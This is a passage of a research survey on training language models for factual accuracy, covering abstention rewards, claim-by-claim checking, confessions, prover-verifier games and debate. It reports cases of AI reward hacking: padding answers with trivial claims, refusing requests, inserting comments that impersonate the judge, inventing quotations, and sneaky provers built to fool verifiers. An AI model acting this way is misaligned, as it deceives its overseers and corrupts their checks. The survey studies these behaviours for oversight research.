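By these figures, both systems showed a wrong answer on about 4.5% of all questions, but the selector showed a correct answer on about 26%, compared with 16% for the filter. The program that marked the answers accepted only listed wordings, so it may have rejected some correct answers. The result on TriviaQA still held after a partial human check.

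On a second set of factual questions, NQ-Open, the selector again beat the filter but scored below a system that always says "I don't know". Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA, so its probabilities were evidently not accurate enough on NQ-Open. A company that adds such a selector would need to test it on its own users' questions.

The failure of reinforcement learning in Terven and colleagues' study doesn't contradict the success of RLEC. Terven and colleagues trained on 504 questions, while He and colleagues made five passes through 30,000. Terven and colleagues also used the gentlest version of the reward throughout, giving 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. He and colleagues found that starting with that version makes it harder for a model to learn when to abstain.

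### A separate reward for owning up

Confidence figures and abstentions don't reveal every kind of dishonesty. A model might ignore an instruction, for example, or write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In December 2025 OpenAI described a method for such cases, called confessions. After answering, the model is asked to write a separate report in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and says whether it followed them. A judge rewards this report only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the answer.

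Keeping the two rewards separate matters for the same reason as in the Brier example. If honest admissions added to the reward for the answer, a model could increase its total reward by misbehaving in ways that are easy to admit.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That figure is low partly because the model often behaved well, so it overstates how reliably the model confesses when it misbehaves. OpenAI describes the improvement from the training as modest.

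Confessions also don't prevent the misconduct they report. They are useful only if a person or program reads and acts on them, and the judge must be able to check what the model did. They don't reveal honest mistakes, since there is no misconduct to report.

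## Checking long answers claim by claim

A date or a sum is easy to mark as right or wrong, but a biography or an explanation of a disease makes dozens of claims and is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each 90% likely to be right, all 20 are right only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. For all 20 to be right 90% of the time, each would have to be about 99.5% likely to be right.

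In real answers, one error often leads to another, so the claims are not independent. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by ChatGPT against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged 35 claims, of which Wikipedia supported 58%, and later claims were wrong more often than earlier ones. About 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so even judging each sentence separately would have been too coarse.

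### One paragraph, step by step

FActScore (Min et al.) and SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) both check an answer one claim at a time. For example, either could be used to check this shortened version of the essay on Swiss women's suffrage: "Swiss women gained the federal vote in 1959, in a referendum open only to men. That year the canton of Vaud gave them the cantonal vote too. Appenzell Innerrhoden did so only in 1990."

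A language model splits the paragraph into short claims that each contain one piece of information. Some claims are unclear out of context, so the model replaces words such as "them" and "did so" with what they refer to. A program then searches for evidence on each claim, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it.

| Claim as first extracted | Self-contained claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
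| Swiss women gained the federal vote in 1959 | (unchanged) | Not supported |
| The referendum was open only to men | The referendum on the federal vote for Swiss women was open only to men | Supported |
| That year Vaud gave them the cantonal vote | The canton of Vaud gave women the cantonal vote in 1959 | Supported |
| Appenzell Innerrhoden did so only in 1990 | Appenzell Innerrhoden gave women the cantonal vote only in 1990 | Supported |

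The score is the precision of the answer:

precision = supported claims / all claims = 3/4

FActScore retrieves evidence from Wikipedia, while SAFE uses Google Search. SAFE also adds instructions to FActScore's splitting prompt and uses a separate prompt to make claims self-contained, according to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025).

The paragraph scores 75%, although its one error is the date the user asked for. Both methods give every claim the same weight, so a wrong answer to the question lowers the score only as much as a wrong detail about a canton.

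"Not supported" also doesn't always mean false. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims from the search engine Perplexity that human checkers had labelled unsupported. Three of the labels were mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong.

### Why precision needs a second number

A model can reach 100% precision by making only three safe claims. FActScore does not penalize this, and it also leaves out any prompt the model declines to answer. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score with the abstention rate and the average number of claims.

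SAFE's designers added a measure of recall, which is how much of the relevant information an answer contains. Nobody can list every relevant fact, so they chose a target number of supported claims, K, and combined the two measures:

recall = min(supported claims / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

With K = 20, an answer with three safe claims, all correct, has a recall of 15% and an F1 of 26%. An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them correct, has a precision, recall and F1 of 80%.

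The same K does not suit every question. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru needs one claim, but a correct one-claim answer would score under 10% with K = 20. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriFact* that a fixed K can overstate coverage on simple questions and understate it on complex ones. They instead built a set of reference facts for each question, from highly rated Reddit answers or from the verified claims of four language models. When they tested 12 models this way, those with the highest precision did not always have the highest recall.

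### How well the scores match human judgement

In the study by Min and colleagues, people who labelled the same claims agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which system wrote the biography. An automatic checker built on a small Llama model came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 points for ChatGPT, but its score for Perplexity was 9.9 points too low. A checker built on ChatGPT almost matched the human score for Perplexity, but its scores for the other two were 5 to 7 points too high.

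The ChatGPT checker was better than the Llama checker at judging individual claims. Its average was further off because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, while the Llama checker's mistakes largely cancelled out. Cancelling errors do little harm when a developer compares two finished models. They matter more in training because each answer gets its own reward, and the policy can learn which false claims the checker accepts.

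Other errors arise before any search, when the language model extracts the claims. Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 everyday prompts and found that 12.7% were incomplete. About half of those had lost a condition. One answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim mentioned only the fall in price. SAFE extracted an average of 24.5 claims per answer and missed another 1.2 about how events were related in time or by cause. Having three language models look for such gaps and then repairing them reduced the number of missing claims by 37%.

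*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a much lower error rate. Of 410 extracted claims, one misstated the original answer and 13 needed more context. However, two of the paper's own authors did the checking, and they covered only 15 answers. The lower rate may also partly reflect a narrower definition of what counts as incomplete.

Removing both kinds of error together is hard because adding context to a claim can also add something that wasn't in the answer. *TriQua* (2026), which compares several extraction methods, found that VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, produced the most self-contained claims, but fewer of them were supported by the original text. Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes cases in which a checker treated a statement with several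 parts as one claim and accepted it on evidence for only some of them.

### From a score to a reward

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, were among the first to train on such scores. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and scored their factual precision with FActScore. In every pair about the same person, they marked the biography with the higher score as preferred, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They did the same with answers to medical questions.

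Paid human checkers confirmed most of the improvement. They found that the Llama 1 version's accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies, similar to the gain FActScore measured, and by 18 points on medical questions, where FActScore measured 27. The method helped less with Llama 2 Chat, which had already been through RLHF. Its wrong claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1, but its errors on medical questions hardly changed.

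DPO learns from answers collected in advance. Online reinforcement learning scores new answers as the policy changes, which gives the policy more chances to correct its errors and more chances to exploit the score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used it to train Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, with this reward:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

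F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, both from VeriScore. W is 1 if a language model picks the answer over the starting model's, and 0 otherwise. For different weights, the table shows averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
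| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding the model for precision and detail led to the highest precision but the worst answers, because the model added correct statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The model called him an immigration attorney, wrote that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

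The researchers rewarded their main model for precision and preference, with no separate reward for detail. Detail increased anyway, possibly in part because the precision score divides the number of correct claims by the total number of claims plus 1. The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it also gives 0.75 to an answer with three claims, all correct, and 0.97 to one with 30. The researchers had no human checkers and used versions of VeriScore for both training and testing, so some of the gain may be specific to VeriScore.

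Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, stopped counting claims. In their method, binary RAR, a language model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages that the researchers saved in advance:

r = 1 if the answer contradicts none of the passages, and 0 otherwise

An invented detail that none of the passages mention doesn't lower the reward, because it doesn't contradict them. "I don't know" also earns a reward of 1. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with binary RAR and, for comparison, another with VeriScore's precision as the reward. Across two tests of long answers, the share of unsupported claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with binary RAR and to 40.6% with VeriScore. The two copies differed more in general usefulness. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.7% to 53.9% with binary RAR and to 42.2% with VeriScore.

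Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models on short and long answers together. A short answer scored 1 if it was right, 0.1 if it was "I don't know" and 0 if it was wrong. A long answer scored 1 only if a reference text supported every claim in it. It then lost up to 0.2 points for garbled or repetitive text and up to 0.2 for containing little information.

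The next table compares the changes in long answers. It uses total claims as a rough measure of length, and some counts come from multiplying or adding published figures.

| Study, model and test | Unsupported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Total claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, biographies | 30% → 11% | 12.2 → 17.1 | 17.4 → 19.1 |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, six tests | 55% → 32% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 45.6 → 39.8 |
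| Chen, Asai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, biographies | 76% → 46% | 8.8 → 8.6 | 30.0 → 13.6 |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, biographies | 71% → 24% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 16.6 → 8.0 |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, LongFact questions | 10% → 3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 22.6 → 14.7 |

The studies used different questions and checkers, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. In the two studies led by Chen, the shares are averages over answers or tests, so they can't be calculated exactly from the counts. Training removed different kinds of claims depending on how much the model knew. On biographies, where Qwen3-8B was mostly wrong, binary RAR cut more than half the claims, and almost all the claims it cut were unsupported. On LongFact, a set of open-ended factual questions, Qwen3-4B was already 90% accurate, and training removed six correct claims per answer along with about two errors.

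### Padding and silence

The choice of reward affects whether an extra claim pays. Suppose an answer has S supported claims out of T, and the model considers adding one that is right with probability p. Under a precision reward, the addition raises the expected score if

(S + p) / (T + 1) > S / T, which is the same as p > S / T

A model whose answer has 8 correct claims out of 10 can raise its expected precision, the share of its claims that are correct, by adding any claim more than 80% likely to be true. Adding ten obvious truths would raise its precision from 80% to 90% without correcting either error.

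Under an all-or-nothing reward, each added claim multiplies the chance of earning the reward by the probability that the claim is right. An uncertain claim therefore lowers that chance, however useful it might be to the reader, and even an obvious truth doesn't raise it. If each claim is independently 90% likely to be right, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 10 raises the chance of a reward from 12% to 35%. Only the KL penalty or some other term in the reward keeps the answer from shrinking.

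When Chen, Asai and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, β, their model wrote short, uninformative answers at 0.001 but stayed informative at 0.003. Wang, Yang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their models made fewer claims on all three long-answer tests, despite the deduction for sparse answers. Their trained Qwen model also refused about 30% of the biography requests. They counted each refusal as a fully correct answer, so refusals account for much of the rise in fully correct biographies from 5% to 44%.

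They tried two other remedies. Rewarding answers that a language model judged more informative than the original model's did not increase the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly did increase it, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests. They also tried replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the share of supported claims, which made little difference to accuracy. They did not report how either version affected ordinary chat, where the VeriScore reward had hurt performance.

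Later methods add more reward terms or use these rewards as baselines. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training and adds a preference reward and a length penalty, which encourages the model to include the right facts and then stop. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which trains models to match long answers to their knowledge, compares its results with the VeriScore reward and binary RAR.

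### Rewarding text that helps a reader forecast

A long answer can also keep an uncertain claim and state how uncertain it is. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues first taught Llama 2 7B to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". During reinforcement learning, the model wrote a passage on a topic, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model received a higher reward when the reader's forecast was better.

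With a logarithmic score, for example, the reward is

r = ln(probability the reader gives to the correct answer)

Suppose the question is when Swiss women gained the federal vote, and the correct answer is 1971. A passage that gives 1971 with 70% confidence might lead the reader to put 70% on 1971, for a reward of −0.36. A passage that states 1959 without any doubt might lead the reader to put only 5% on 1971, for a reward of −3.0. A passage that omits the date, such as one that makes three safe claims about Swiss cantons, leaves the reader guessing and also scores badly.

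In automatic and human evaluations, the trained model was about as accurate as models fine-tuned for factuality, and better calibrated. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies. But training requires questions with known answers, and real readers may not interpret "fairly sure" as the simulated reader did.

### Quotes and citations

Another approach is to give the reader the evidence. In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to search the web and quote passages to support its answers. Human judges preferred the best version's answers 56% of the time over those written by the people who had demonstrated the task. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on these judges' comparisons, and it still tended to score longer answers higher, so quotations did not prevent that bias.

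DeepMind's 2022 model GopherCite had to support each answer with a word-for-word quotation. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, but a person still has to decide whether it supports the answer. Human raters accepted 80% of GopherCite's answers to a selection of factual questions and 67% of its answers to questions that called for an explanation. When the model declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. Its developers warned that a source can support a false claim.

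Commercial systems then adopted citations without such strict rules. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected from Perplexity in 2023, 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones had a citation, so cited sentences were no more likely to be supported than uncited ones. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang examined four AI search engines that year. The engines' citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

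Newer "deep research" systems search many pages and write long reports. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of these systems and of AI search engines, found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. Systems have changed since then, so these figures may not describe reports from late 2026. Citation errors are easy to miss, because most readers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link.

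### Scoring well without informing the reader

The easiest way to game a precision score is to state the obvious. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for trivially true facts about the footballer Adil Rami, repeated in different words. The output described him as a professional player who belonged to a squad and played in a league, and it scored 81.5% on FActScore.

Their remedy is a filter between extraction and checking. It gives each claim c a weight

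w(c) = −ln P(c | facts true of anyone in the category)

For a biography, those facts might be that the subject exists, breathes and is a person. A claim that is 99% likely given such facts has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of 3.0. The filter then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another, so ten versions of "he is a footballer" count at most once.

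Vague claims are harder to filter. "She contributed to several organisations" is more informative than "she exists", but almost no evidence could refute it. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that training on the VeriScore reward moved a model towards general statements like this. An all-or-nothing reward neither encourages nor penalises them, but a forecasting reward does penalise them, because a reader who learns only about "several organisations" can't say which ones.

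Claims that are specific, relevant and true can also mislead when taken together. Every claim in a leaflet would pass if it said that 90% of people who took a cold remedy recovered within ten days and that none had serious side effects, but left out that 90% of people who took nothing recovered just as fast. Min and colleagues give a milder example, a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but not how she regained her place and became queen. They caution that their score may not suit text that deceives by implication. Reference facts help to catch such omissions only if they include what the answer left out.

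Finally, a model that chooses its own sources can choose ones that agree with it. A report could cite three real pages that support a disputed claim and ignore ten that don't. *DeepTRACE* found that deep research systems remained highly one-sided on debated questions, although this could have causes other than the choice of sources. A developer can reduce the risk in training by keeping the evidence out of the policy's control. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a reference answer to search for pages before training began, so the policy's output could not change which pages the checker had.

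## Training with a verifier or an opposing model

If the checker never changes during training, the policy can learn which false claims the checker accepts. Developers can respond by retraining the checker on answers that fooled it, or by rewarding a second model for finding faults in each answer. Both methods assume that judging an argument takes less ability than writing one, which would let a small model or a busy person supervise a stronger system.

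### A verifier that trains on its own mistakes

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, showed why training with a verifier might be needed. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when evaluating these solutions as when evaluating less heavily optimised ones.

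The proposed remedy is a game between a strong model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, which scores them. The researchers call solutions checkable if they meet two conditions. Completeness means the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it. No neural network meets these conditions perfectly, so the researchers wanted a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and few wrong ones under a limited set of attacks.

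In each round of the game, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. In the first round, all the solutions come from the untrained prover, so the incorrect ones contain ordinary mistakes. The prover then trains against this verifier, and its prompt randomly assigns it one of two roles. It earns a reward for convincing solutions, which must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. The researchers add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models, so a trick that fooled the verifier in one round tends to fail in the next.

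In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round of training, the sneaky prover's solution was correct until the last line, where it wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, and its final answer was 75. Every multiplication in the second solution is correct, so a checker can find the error only by comparing the solution with the problem.

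The reward depends on V′, the solution's verifier score minus the average for its batch:

R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role

R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role

R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. The last line puts persuasion ahead of correctness, since a helpful prover loses 1 point for a correct solution that scores below average but only 0.2 points for a wrong one that scores 0.2 above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles had developed different styles, which let the verifier recognise the style instead of the error.

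The verifier became more robust with the reward shown above. The researchers trained separate attackers solely to fool it, and these generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. The helpful prover's accuracy also rose from round to round.

To test whether people benefited too, the researchers gave 75 checkers 45 seconds per solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. The checkers became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those of the untrained model, which solved far fewer problems. The study left out problems that the prover always or never solved, so it covers only problems where a checker had real reason for doubt.

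The evidence on the sneaky prover's solutions is weaker. People caught fewer of its errors in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study in which ten checkers saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, and the researchers call the data potentially flawed. If the decline is real, the likely reason is that the verifier was retrained after every round and the people were not.

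The method also depends on the difference in size between the two models. Training went similarly when the verifier's pretraining used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much compute as the prover's. When it used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not improve over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor tuning as the cause of either failure.

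### The legibility tax and the translator

According to OpenAI, training with the game preserved only half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put the final accuracies at about 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone. This loss is called the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that it arises because the model has to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader, and that a second model could write the explanation.

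Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They first trained a solver, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, solely for correct answers. They then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. A sneaky translator, which received the correct answer so that it could avoid giving that answer, wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers.

They call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. On 1,024 new problems, 99.8% of translations met this condition.

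| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game, as reproduced by Kim and Lee | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy has disappeared, but this was almost guaranteed because the translator copies the solver's answer. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, which is what matters. They report only that the text generally became shorter and better structured.

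One of their samples is not encouraging. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated 126 for today and then gave the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and gave 126. The two solutions differ mainly in the final number, so a checker has to do the addition to know which is right. A translation can also count as faithful and still invent the reasoning, because the condition for faithfulness covers only the answer.

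Another difficulty is that a faithful translator must defend the solver's wrong answers, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. The reward uses the known answer to deduct points for a convincing defence of an error. With four translations per problem, however, that deduction can't exceed about 1.7 points, while a translation that scores below average loses 2. The translator therefore still does better by making a wrong answer look fairly convincing, and only the verifier's soundness protects the reader.

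The comparison with the ordinary game is also uncertain. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game's prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy. Current reasoning models can already do this, so a developer could train only the visible answer for legibility.

### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models defend different answers and take turns criticising each other. A judge then picks a side, and the model that defended it earns a reward. The hope is that models will find it harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

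Debate could help a judge check a one-word answer, such as "no" to the question of whether a company has broken any laws. If an opposing model says that page 212 of the company's records shows an illegal payment, the dispute narrows to that page. If the first model replies that the payment was a lawful deposit, the dispute narrows again, perhaps to the wording of one clause. The judge then has to read only that clause.

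The larger the argument, the more checking a debate saves the judge. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, each of which depends on ten more, and each of those on another ten. An opponent who disputes one claim at each level leaves the judge only one of the 1,000 bottom-level statements to check. That is enough if the opponent always knows which claim is false. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show that, under ideal play, a judge can settle far harder questions this way than by checking a single written argument.

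"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

### Debate against a single adviser

Researchers test whether the opponent matters by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Usually, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy resembles an ordinary chat with a persuasive model that may be mistaken.

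Early results depended on who could see the evidence. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer reading questions. A year later, Michael and colleagues let human debaters quote from a story the judge could not see, and judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of task. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, up from 48% and 60% without help. Training or selecting the debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate, the opposite of what happened when a single model tried to change people's political opinions.

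Much of this benefit may come from showing the judge parts of a text that it couldn't otherwise read. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested weaker models as judges on mathematics, code and logic as well. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. But when the judge could already see all the evidence, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

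Newer experiments with people have used questions closer to everyday disputes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aviation. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three turns of up to 100 words each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant.

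These figures are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement might have come from simply looking at the question again. After the conversations, the two groups were only nine points apart. With 507 people split across five conditions, that gap could be due to chance.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. The table shows results for judges with no instructions about what to believe. Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant.

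| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had more chances to mislead them and fewer to correct them. That doesn't explain the result for Gemma, which started with room to improve and ended near chance.

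*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its version of debate, one model solves a problem, and a critic from the same model agrees or disagrees with the solution. Neither has to defend an answer it has judged false, which makes consultancy a fairer comparison. The problems are programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and no information is hidden from the judge. The last column gives the change from consultancy in macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions.

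| Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
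| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept wrong solutions less often. Their false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A good critic gave judges something to test, such as an input that makes a program fail.

Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, yet its criticism didn't help the judge. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling them apart, and the judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis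 because there were only five pairings.

They also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judge did about as well with the solution and one independent criticism as with a full debate, so a developer who only wants to check finished answers could skip the later rounds.

### Training against a critic

A judge that assesses finished answers well may still fail once a policy has been trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and also acted as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

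Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and it did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed close to their initial reliability for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

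This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's criticisms. In early trials, the criticisms kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. A penalty for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but the limit also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The writer's solutions had no such limit.

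One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the writer reply restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge, although the writer also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

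When the writer was asked for numbered steps of limited length, with no critic, accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell quickly. A format that looks easy to check seems to give little protection if the judge can still be fooled.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, went less well. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly won by raising spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the policy in that study had already mastered most of its easier problems, so it had less to gain from better mathematics.

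### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate works only if the honest side can point to the false step. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", which make this impossible. A dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in 100 plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong. The opponent may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the error. If only one step is flawed and the opponent has to pick a step at random, the judge will see the flaw 1% of the time.

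The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. The judge can't reject every long argument that the opponent distrusts, because many correct arguments are just as hard to examine.

Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, lets the opponent express doubt without locating the error. The prover breaks its claim into steps, and the opponent, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each step is true. The prover must then pick a step and argue that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

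Suppose the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a probability of 97.7%. If the steps are independent and all of them are necessary, the conclusion has a probability of 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The estimator has therefore rejected the conclusion without identifying any particular step as flawed. A prover that can't identify the flawed step either can't show that these estimates are wrong.

An honest prover with a correct 100-step argument faces the same small doubts, unless it can demonstrate that individual steps are certain. The guarantee therefore covers only conclusions with a stable argument, in which small changes to the steps' probabilities barely change the conclusion's probability. For example, if a conclusion needs only a majority of 100 independent pieces of evidence to hold, lowering the probability of each to 97.7% hardly affects it. The honest side can win on such claims without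 much more computing power than its opponent. The result is theoretical and does not establish how many important questions have stable arguments.

Breaking an argument into steps also takes away context. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

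### Choosing from a short list

A developer can also have the system answer without giving an argument. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), considered a system that only answers questions and might try to manipulate its users. In one of their designs, people write a short list of possible answers, the system picks one, and an automatic process scores the choice by what happens later.

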